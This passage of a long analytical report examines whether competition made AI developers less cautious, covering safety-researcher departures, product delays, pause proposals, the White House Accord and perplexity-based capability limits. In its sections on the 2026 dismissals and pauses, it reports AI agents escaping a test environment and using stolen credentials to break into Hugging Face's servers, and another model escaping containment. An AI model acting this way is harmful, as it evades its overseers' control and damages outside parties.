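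Both leaders resigned in May 2024, within two days of GPT-4o's launch. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI safely. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), he thought the company should spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models. OpenAI disbanded the team and said it was spreading the work across the company. Fortune reported the same month that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never come close to giving it 20%.

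OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had in 2023, so it could have kept its promise while the team's share of the total shrank. If a company's computing power triples every year, 20% of the original amount is less than 7% of the total after one year and about 2% after two.

Senators raised the promise again in July 2024 in a letter to OpenAI about its safety practices, published by Senator Schatz's office. They also asked whether independent experts could test its models before release. Altman then said OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety work across the whole company. This may be a larger amount, but it covers anything OpenAI classifies as safety, including filters that its products would need anyway.

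Leike's complaint is good evidence that OpenAI put products ahead of long-term safety research. It is weaker evidence about competition, because using chips to serve customers earns money whether or not a company has rivals. The team had also lost influence because Sutskever, one of its leaders, had joined other board members in dismissing Altman in November 2023. Altman returned as chief executive within days, and a team in that position might have had trouble getting chips at any company.

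OpenAI's leaders replied that they were willing to release a model later if it needed more time to meet their safety standard. By the end of May they had also created a Safety and Security Committee. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, writes that the committee had the same job as the old team but that Altman led it. Altman left the committee in September.

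### The right to warn

Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance, resigned from OpenAI in April 2024. He refused to sign its exit agreement, which prohibited former staff from disparaging the company. Vox reported in May that people who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo expected to give up shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. After the report, Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company released former staff from the terms, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

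These agreements make it hard to interpret the silence of people who left OpenAI before May 2024. William Saunders left the Superalignment team in February 2024 but did not publicly compare OpenAI to the company that built the Titanic until that summer. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that it had also used non-disparagement agreements, and said it would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. Owning shares can discourage criticism even without such a contract, since former employees lose money if they damage the company.

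On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously. They argued that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, and they made four requests:

- Companies should not stop people from criticising them over risks.
- Staff should have an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts.
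- Companies should support open criticism.
- Companies should not retaliate against staff who go public after other channels have failed.

The letter is mainly evidence about secrecy, because it describes no particular unsafe decision and blames profit more than rivalry. Kokotajlo went further in the New York Times, accusing OpenAI of "recklessly racing" to be first. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan cited that article when they wrote to Altman about OpenAI's treatment of whistleblowers (Warren and Trahan, 2024).

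OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, that spring after a dispute over security. According to his account, which Mowshowitz relays in *OpenAI #8*, he had written a memo warning that the company was poorly protected against espionage, particularly by China. He shared it with the board after a major security incident and received an official warning for doing so. He says OpenAI later dismissed him over a planning document he had sent to outside researchers for comment. OpenAI denied that his security concerns were the reason.

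### Departures without a protest

When Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, the company closed the team he had led, which advised on how ready OpenAI and the world were for AGI. He left mainly because he wanted to publish more freely and be more independent, although news reports often listed him among the people who had left over safety. He wrote that OpenAI, other frontier developers and the world were all unready for AGI, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. A company with no competitors could also be unready, so his statement does not by itself show that competition made OpenAI less cautious.

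Schulman, another of OpenAI's founders, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 to concentrate on alignment research. He said a lack of support for that research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving. If he meant it, anyone who counts every departing safety researcher as a critic would be wrong about him.

A company can also change its safety work without anyone leaving. In July 2024, OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry from the head of its Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, to research on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down the following spring. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, OpenAI announced neither change publicly, and a spokesperson said several teams now shared the work. In February 2026, the company dissolved its small Mission Alignment team. Spreading safety work across teams may bring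 it closer to the people who build the models, but it also leaves fewer senior people whose main job is to raise safety concerns.

### The resignations of 2026

Two researchers resigned publicly in the same week of February 2026. Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, wrote that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises, of which AI was only one. He said he had often seen, in himself and at the company, how hard it was to act on one's values, and that he might study poetry. He resigned two weeks before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, but he did not mention the commitment or any rival.

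Hitzig, an economist who had worked on policy at OpenAI, was much more specific. She resigned because the company had begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT, where people confide their health problems and private beliefs. She expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's rules but feared the income would give the company a growing reason to override them. In her argument revenue erodes caution, which fits Addison's prediction well, but the argument would apply equally to a monopolist.

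Turner's reason for leaving Google DeepMind had more to do with government. Kanchwala (2026), in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*, reports that Google had signed a Pentagon deal that Turner thought lacked safeguards against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Turner had spent months asking for stronger restrictions, and about 600 Google employees reportedly opposed the deal. Anthropic had refused similar terms earlier in the year. Google may have been more willing to accept because Anthropic had left the business open, but Turner's stated objection was to the terms.

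Coxon made the clearest complaint about competition. On 8 September he announced he was leaving Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026) reports in *'Gambling with our lives'* that he said both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight.

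Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead. He was worried about the future, saying "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also described "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help people justify pressing on. His evidence about Anthropic is mostly a forecast by someone who knows the work, plus an observation about how colleagues talked. *Fortune*'s headline gave a different impression by referring to what he had seen in three years "at the lab", although he had spent most of that time at OpenAI.

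Coxon had little to gain financially. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and he still owned shares in OpenAI, which he criticised just as harshly. His most senior supporter was Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger said Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, but Hubinger kept his job. People who agree about the danger can evidently disagree about whether leaving helps, so a resignation partly reflects where someone thinks they can do the most good.

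### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate independently. By 1 October OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact at OpenAI, Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's investigation, and Wang had been a programme manager on the safety team.

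OpenAI said that an investigation had found breaches of its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not describe the misconduct. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the sensitive information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

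According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report of 22 October, OpenAI's security staff asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had set messages to disappear in chats on the messaging app Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. OpenAI had not approved Signal for this use, but said this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

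The researchers published a four-page letter on 8 October in which they denied any wrongdoing in their contact with METR. They also denied leaking concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports their individual explanations:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, without putting it in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
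- Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said it had given her that access for recruiting, and that the IT department had not removed it when she asked.
- Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems easy to monitor, believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety above its short-term corporate interests. The letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

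Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a rule on information while doing useful safety work. Disappearing messages would have made it harder for OpenAI to check what the researchers had shared, but many people use them for ordinary privacy. There is no public evidence on whether OpenAI also dismisses people in other departments for similar breaches, which would be the best test. The law probably offers the researchers little help. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who explains that California protects whistleblowers who report internally or to the government, but not those who report to private organisations.

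Neither account shows that competition caused the dismissals. Competition may have made secrecy more important, because details of a company's infrastructure are more valuable when rivals are close behind. A developer could then tighten its secrecy for commercial reasons and make outside review harder without meaning to punish safety staff. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to restrict METR's access, while OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Whatever OpenAI intended, a researcher who has seen a guard escort a colleague out may hesitate to contact an evaluator.

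### What a count of departures can show

Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that OpenAI had started the year with about 30 people working on the safety of AGI and had about 16 left. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that 67% of OpenAI's employees were still there two years after joining, which corresponds to about 18% leaving each year. At that rate, a team of 30 would lose about four people in eight months, compared with about 14 by Kokotajlo's figures.

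If his count is right, the loss was therefore much larger than ordinary turnover can explain. But he had just left the company himself, and he decided whose work to include. The 14 people also had the same bosses, had been through the same boardroom crisis, and in many cases had lost the same team. One cause may explain most of their departures, so they are not 14 independent judgements about OpenAI's caution.

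As companies grow, more people leave even if nothing is wrong. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) puts Anthropic's staff at more than 5,000. According to SignalFire, 80% of Anthropic's employees are still there after two years, which would mean that about 530 leave in a typical year. If one in 20 works on safety, about 26 safety staff would leave each year even if the company had not become less cautious. Journalists would be unlikely to cover most of these departures, but would cover a researcher who resigned with a warning.

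People also left over safety before the market became crowded. Anthropic's seven founders quit OpenAI around the end of 2020, when OpenAI had little revenue and few close rivals. Former employees told Nolan that the founders also distrusted OpenAI's leaders, and some said that Altman and Amodei had clashed personally. So complaints about trust began before the intense competition that followed ChatGPT.

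Only two of the 13 people in the table, Kokotajlo and Coxon, blamed a race. The others may not have known why their managers made the decisions they disliked, and a manager under pressure from a rival may talk only about products and deadlines. Still, the complaints mostly concern revenue, secrecy, military work and trust in particular leaders.

### Where the leavers went

Departures can reduce a developer's caution as well as show that it has declined. A researcher who resigns can no longer argue for a longer test or ask for more chips, and colleagues may find it easier to approve the next release. The most worried people are probably the most likely to resign in protest, so those who remain will be less worried on average.

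Hiring can change a company's culture even faster. Suppose 150 of a company's first 200 employees joined because of safety, and one in five of the next 4,800 did. The share would fall from 75% to 22% even if nobody resigned. Anthropic seems to recognise the problem. According to Mills (2026), in an earlier *Scoop*, Amodei worries that people are joining for the wrong reasons, and interviewers now ask candidates a blunt question about money. Former employees told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. An enormous valuation could attract people who join for the wrong reasons even if a company had no rivals.

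Leike joined Anthropic two weeks after resigning, and Coxon had also moved there from OpenAI. When a safety researcher changes employers, the industry may lose no expertise, and the researcher may get more support. But the old employer becomes less careful, which could be enough to cause a disaster, and the new one becomes a stronger competitor. Researchers outside safety also move to competitors. Southern (2026) reports in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* that Noam Shazeer and John Jumper, two of Google's best-known AI researchers, left for OpenAI and Anthropic within a week of each other in June 2026. In *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind*, Kahn (2026) treats such losses as a sign that Google might be falling behind.

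Others left the frontier developers altogether. Kokotajlo went on to lead the AI Futures Project, and Brundage founded a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies. They can speak more freely now but no longer have access to unreleased models.

In June 2024 Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, another company trying to build superintelligence. It planned to release no products until it had built a safe one, so that short-term commercial pressure would not affect its work. He apparently thought such pressure was a real threat to safety, and this may be part of why he resigned, though he did not give that reason at the time.

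## When developers held back, and their proposals to slow down together

Commercial AI developers have also held back some of their products. These cases are evidence against a simple decline in caution. The strength of that evidence depends on what the company gave up, how long it waited, and whether it had a business reason to wait anyway.

### Delays from 2023 to 2025

Most of the documented safety delays in these years concerned a single feature or a minor product. The table lists the clearest ones.

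| What the company held back | How long | Stated reason | Other possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's ability to read images (OpenAI) | March to September 2023 | Risks such as identifying strangers from photographs | Shortage of chips |
| Pictures of people made by Gemini (Google) | February to August 2024 | Historically inaccurate pictures | Ridicule and political criticism |
| Voice Engine, which copies a voice from a 15-second sample (OpenAI) | From March 2024; still restricted a year later | Impersonation | Legal risk |
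| ChatGPT's advanced voice mode (OpenAI) | About a month, to 30 July 2024 | Detecting and refusing some content | Too little capacity for millions of users |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | About three weeks, to 5 August 2025 | More safety tests | Strong new rival |

OpenAI probably gave up the most by holding back Voice Engine, since the start-up ElevenLabs was building a business on the same kind of voice copying. But voice copying mattered little to OpenAI, which earned most of its money from ChatGPT.

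OpenAI had a particularly good safety reason to delay gpt-oss, because it could not recall the model once people had downloaded it. But it was going to give the model away, so waiting three more weeks cost it almost no revenue. Moonshot had also released a strong downloadable model, Kimi K2, on the day Altman announced the delay, and OpenAI may have wanted time to respond. No company in these cases kept its best model off the market.

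### Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to offer its new model, Claude Mythos, to the public. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the company revealed on 7 April that the model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Anthropic gave access to selected companies and organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair the flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

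The general public waited only a few months for a comparable model. By the third quarter, Anthropic was selling Claude Fable to everyone. It has not said how much revenue it lost by waiting, and any loss is hard to see in its accounts because revenue more than doubled in the second quarter.

Restricting Mythos also had commercial advantages. Anthropic offered the selected organisations up to $100 million of free use, after which it would charge them five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6. A large model needs many chips, so Anthropic might have struggled to serve everyone who wanted to use Mythos. The restriction also made it harder for competitors to train their own models on Mythos's answers. Saying that a product is too powerful to sell is also effective advertising.

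Anthropic withheld its strongest model from paying customers before an accident forced it to, which is still the best example of restraint in these years. It would be stronger evidence that a developer can resist race pressure if a rival had been about to sell an equally capable model, because a developer with a comfortable lead can take precautions anyway.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped training some of its models after its agents attacked outside companies in July 2026. Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced the company to pause. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had moved resources from frontier training to safety. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that the company was also slowing the release of new models.

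A second pause followed in September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* links it to a separate incident on 20 September, when an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment. OpenAI had also planned to release a new model that month but dropped the plan after its researchers raised concerns, according to *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026) in Moveable Feed, a newsletter that relays other reports.

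OpenAI's leaders later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI" (quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, 2026). They gave no figure. Experts interviewed for BFM.ru's *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили* doubted that OpenAI was willing to give its competitors time and suspected that it partly wanted publicity.

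OpenAI has not published how many training days it lost. It gave SecureBio access to GPT-6.2 Astra 36 days after the September incident and released the model 22 days later. Epoch found that the model roughly tied Anthropic's best. OpenAI might have been ahead without the pause, but it did not fall visibly behind. It may have trained most of that model before September, in which case the pause will affect a later one.

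Commercial motives could explain part of this too. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that heavy use of GPT-6 Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company that is short of chips loses less by pausing training, since it may be able to use some of its training chips to serve customers.

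Even a monopolist would have to react if its software broke into other companies, because it could face lawsuits and angry customers. Still, the pauses support the optimistic forecast that early failures would make developers more careful.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pretraining its next frontier model in January instead of November. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Unlike OpenAI's pauses, the delay was not a response to a particular incident, according to Amodei.

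Anthropic wants the time to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. It is also moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that make its models more capable to safety work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). That is a real sacrifice, because few people have these skills and rivals want to hire them.

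Amodei called six weeks "substantial", since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Scores on Epoch's index have recently risen by about 14 points a year, so six weeks amount to about 1.6 points, or a third of the margin by which Claude Fable 5.2 beat the previous record. But METR had just estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at some tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company working twice as fast would make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it used to make in 92.

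Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, adding roughly $260 billion to its value. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that linked the early part of this rise to the news. Parekh also notes that the shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before, so some of the rise may have been a recovery. Investors may also have thought six weeks too short to matter, or expected the regulation that Amodei proposed on the same day to help Anthropic. He made the announcement 11 days after the shares began trading, when the company already had its $81 billion.

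### From an option to pause to a petition

While making these decisions alone, developers also began asking for a way to slow down together. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, though the call did not oblige it to slow down. Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the wise tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. If governments are that slow, they have to prepare a way to pause long before anyone needs it.

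In July, employees of the leading companies published a petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which urged Washington to back work with other countries on ways of controlling the speed of automated AI research. They explained that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

The petition eventually had 1,386 signatories. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) lists 1,134 as of 28 July, including 533 who worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. That was about a tenth of Anthropic's staff, but only a tiny fraction of Google's. The signatories included Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki, as well as Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic six weeks later.

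The signatories wanted different things. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Sutskever thought pacing would work only if it was international, and that a bad version could make things worse. Schulman, by then chief scientist at the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

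### Amodei's three steps

By early September OpenAI was publicly appealing for someone to slow the race (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Altman also talked to his staff about a joint voluntary pause. On 12 September Amodei published the most detailed plan so far, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He said he had changed his mind about the need to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because the attack by OpenAI's agents had shown what a more capable group of misaligned agents might do within 6 to 12 months.

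His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Having evaluators on site does not slow a company down, although the company gives up some secrecy and may be embarrassed. It could still help companies keep to a joint pace later, as Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests.

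The second step may break antitrust law, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei said some kinds of coordination would need government support. For the third step, he suggested starting with a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and agreeing to a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still.

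He rejected the idea that companies should have slowed down in 2023. He argued that the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones, so nobody could have made good use of the extra time. That argument would excuse the early years of the race, but it is hard to reconcile with the GPT-4 tester's recollection that dangerous abilities were discovered late.

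Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would admit them too. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he thought the company could address safety without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption. OpenAI also said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, though it already saw advantages in staying private. Elon Musk agreed that development needed to slow down. Chen's *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also endorsed Amodei's call. Neither Musk nor Hassabis is known to have made a promise like Altman's at the time.

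### What the Accord requires

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, together with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed an agreement with President Trump. It is named the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, though most people call it the White House Accord.

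*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes the accord's main terms. Each company will set up strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check whether they work, and have a committee of its board consider the results. The signatories added that it might make sense to turn these steps into law later. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and planned to name about ten people to oversee it.

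These terms don't limit how fast a company may advance, require it to stop after a bad audit, or set a fine for ignoring them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed them up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord resembles Amodei's first step, with auditors in place of embedded evaluators, but contains nothing like his second, so Gan expects it to slow the race very little. Parts of it were not new, since OpenAI had created a safety committee in 2024.

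Amodei signed, but said on the same day that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Audits may help a later agreement by showing that companies keep their promises, but they may also give politicians a reason to think the problem has already been dealt with.

### A limit measured in perplexity

On 30 November, the day Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They want "evolving limits" on how much smarter than people AI may become, with developers showing that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They also defend competition, which they think drives progress and helps prevent a concentration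 of power.

Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits in *People must remain in control of the future*. He has a point. The limit rises whenever developers are satisfied with their safeguards, so it restrains them only if someone else judges whether those safeguards are good enough, and Altman and Brockman did not name anyone to do that.

A limit also needs a measure, and Pachocki (2026) had suggested one eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A pretrained model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of a text. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it assigned to the fragment that actually came next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Lower values mean better predictions.

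OpenAI measures this on internal code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical problems. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct fragment rose from 37% to 47%. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would not go below a certain loss until their monitoring of AI behaviour met an agreed milestone.

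Perplexity has an advantage over limits on computing power, because a developer can build a better model from the same chips by improving its methods. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) made this point but doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the perplexity numbers gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

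On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work on shared measures, but raised several objections. Each company tests its models on its own code, so their scores are not comparable. Companies could also manipulate the measure. And loss does not measure anything a model learns after pretraining, including through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results.

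In Kaplan's example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, near 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's capability index and o1 scores 142.5. If that index uses the same scale as Epoch's, the gap equals more than a year of progress at the recent rate. A limit on loss alone would therefore push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

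The limit would be easy to manipulate. Companies normally want their models to score as well as possible, but a company close to the limit would want a worse score, and could get one by testing its model on harder code. Kaplan wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies, which would make this more difficult. Pachocki has since told MIT Technology Review that "We must establish a stopping point", so the two companies now agree more on the need for a limit than on how to measure it.

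### Whether releases slowed

Developers had not slowed noticeably by early December. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and Claude Fable 5.2 48 days after that. In 2025, the gaps between its three Opus releases were 75 and 111 days. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after the Accord. Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch's index, so the new models were not unusually weak. The main exception to this continued pace is the model OpenAI reportedly dropped in September.

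However, release dates are a poor early test. Before they began calling for a slowdown, developers had probably already trained much of what they released in autumn. Anthropic's delay affects a model whose pretraining will not begin until January, so customers could not notice it before 2027. Amodei also said progress would still seem fast under his plan. The dates show that both companies kept selling new models while they waited for a joint agreement.

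### Admissions or excuses

An executive who says that competition prevents restraint admits to taking risks but also blames everyone else for them. That makes the admission less convincing, because people usually believe an admission when it harms the person making it. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocked Altman's position: "If only there was someone who could do something about it." What executives say about competition is therefore weaker evidence than what they give up or the same complaint from their employees. The 267 people who had signed the July petition anonymously by the end of that month could not have been seeking publicity, though many of them probably own shares in their companies.

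In Chen's less flattering interpretation, the appeals let the largest developers present themselves as the natural choice to write safety rules, and these companies can afford compliance costs that would hurt smaller competitors. Twenty-six state attorneys general asked Congress to regulate AI without shielding the leading companies from competition.

The proposals differ in how well they would serve that purpose. Audits and embedded evaluators cost a small company proportionally more. A limit on the rate of progress would preserve the existing order, because a leader four months ahead would stay ahead. But a ceiling like the one OpenAI proposes would stop the leader first and let everyone else catch up, including any Chinese developers that had not agreed to it. A company that mainly wanted protection would be unlikely to choose a ceiling unless it expected the limit to rise whenever the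 company got close.

The suspicion that companies are making excuses is harder to dismiss. Altman said that OpenAI could act without waiting for a law, and Anthropic delayed its next model on its own four months after its leaders had signed a petition about the pressure not to delay. Competition evidently leaves room for some restraint. Amodei also wants a law that makes developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to improve the next one, but Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a wait of 14 days. It may have chosen the shorter wait because it thinks a longer one would cause it to lose ground to its rivals, or because 14 days hardly disturbs its plans.

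## Whether competition caused the changes

The ideal test of whether competition made AI developers less cautious would be to watch the same companies build the same technology without rivals. Economists have sometimes come close to this in older industries, where the number of rivals varies from street to street or a new law changes the market. There are too few frontier AI developers for such a study, and they all face much the same market. But studies of older industries suggest when we should expect competition to make companies careless.

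### Car inspections and nuclear plants

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 private facilities in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so garages couldn't compete on price, but they could attract customers by passing cars that should have failed. An owner whose car failed was 11% less likely to return the next year, and a regular customer could be worth more than $2,000 a year in servicing and repairs.

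Each extra facility within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points, after allowing for its model, age, mileage and neighbourhood. Only 7% of cars failed, so each nearby rival eliminated more than 1% of the failures. The effect grew with each additional rival up to about the sixth. Facilities open for less than a year became the most lenient in response to competition.

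Garages in crowded areas might pass more cars for other reasons, such as learning tricks from their neighbours. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked at 442 facilities that inspect only their owners' vehicles, such as police cars, so they don't have to win customers. These facilities did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours. Competition also had little effect on the results of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

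*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found almost the opposite. After several American states restructured their electricity markets, utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power producers, whose prices were not regulated. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman compared the change in safety at the reactors sold with the change at the other reactors over the same period. This difference-in-differences method cancels out anything that affected the whole industry equally. Safety improved after the sales, even though the reactors also generated more electricity.

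*Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?*, an article on a Columbia Law School blog, reports a similar pattern across many industries. Companies under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have fewer injuries.

These results probably differ because of who is harmed when safety fails. Extra pollution harms strangers, and the customer wants the garage to break the rule. A reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. In an earlier version of the study, Hausman (2011) mentions the argument that profit-seeking owners would work hard to avoid costly shutdowns. Injured workers also cost their employer money.

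The nuclear study is a better test of the profit motive than of rivalry. The new owners could keep more of what they earned, but none of them could win the market by starting a reactor first. Hausman could also measure only fairly frequent problems. No American power reactor has melted down since 1979, so nobody can tell from such data whether the sales changed the risk of a meltdown.

AI resembles both industries, since customers notice an unreliable model but bear little of the harm from one that helps someone make a weapon. If AI follows the same pattern, competition should make models more reliable while weakening protection against rare harms to outsiders, unless a regulator makes those harms expensive for the developer.

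### Before and after a rival's launch

If competition reduces caution, companies should become less careful soon after a rival's success. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Google began to reconsider how much risk it would accept. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 23 days after Google's Gemini 3, reportedly over the objections of employees who wanted more time. The hurried tests of GPT-4o also fit this pattern, since OpenAI launched the model the day before Google's annual developer conference.

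When a company loosens its rules, a rival has nearly always launched a model recently, whether or not the launch caused the change. Suppose rivals release an important model every three weeks on average, at random times. The chance that a randomly chosen day falls within two weeks after a launch is then 1 − e^(−14/21), or about 49%. Even if competition always led a company to loosen its rules within two weeks of a launch, a change in that window would be only about twice as likely if competition caused it as if the timing were a coincidence. If important launches come six months apart on average, the chance of a coincidence falls to about 7%, and the change would be roughly 13 times as likely if competition caused it. The Google episode happened when launches were still rare, so its timing is much better evidence that competition was the cause than the timing of anything OpenAI did in 2025.

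There is little evidence on whether developers become more cautious when competitive pressure eases, because it has seldom eased. The longest such period ran from March 2023 to March 2024, when no competitor's model matched GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena. OpenAI held back some features during that year. But it also reportedly kept refusing its Superalignment team's requests for chips throughout the team's ten months, and it was in first place for about eight of them. OpenAI may have been worried about losing its lead, but a company that neglects long-term safety research while comfortably ahead might well neglect it without any rivals.

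Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos in April 2026, when it seemed well ahead, as the race models would predict. However, the model was ahead partly because it was so good at finding security flaws, which also made it dangerous. A company that simply takes more care with more dangerous models would have done the same.

Competition explains the events of late 2026 least well. OpenAI paused training twice and Anthropic postponed its next model while the two companies were nearly level, so something other than a comfortable lead must have made them more careful. The most obvious cause is the attack by OpenAI's agents in July. Rivals' launches can explain some hurried releases, but not all the changes in caution since 2023.

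### Comparing developers

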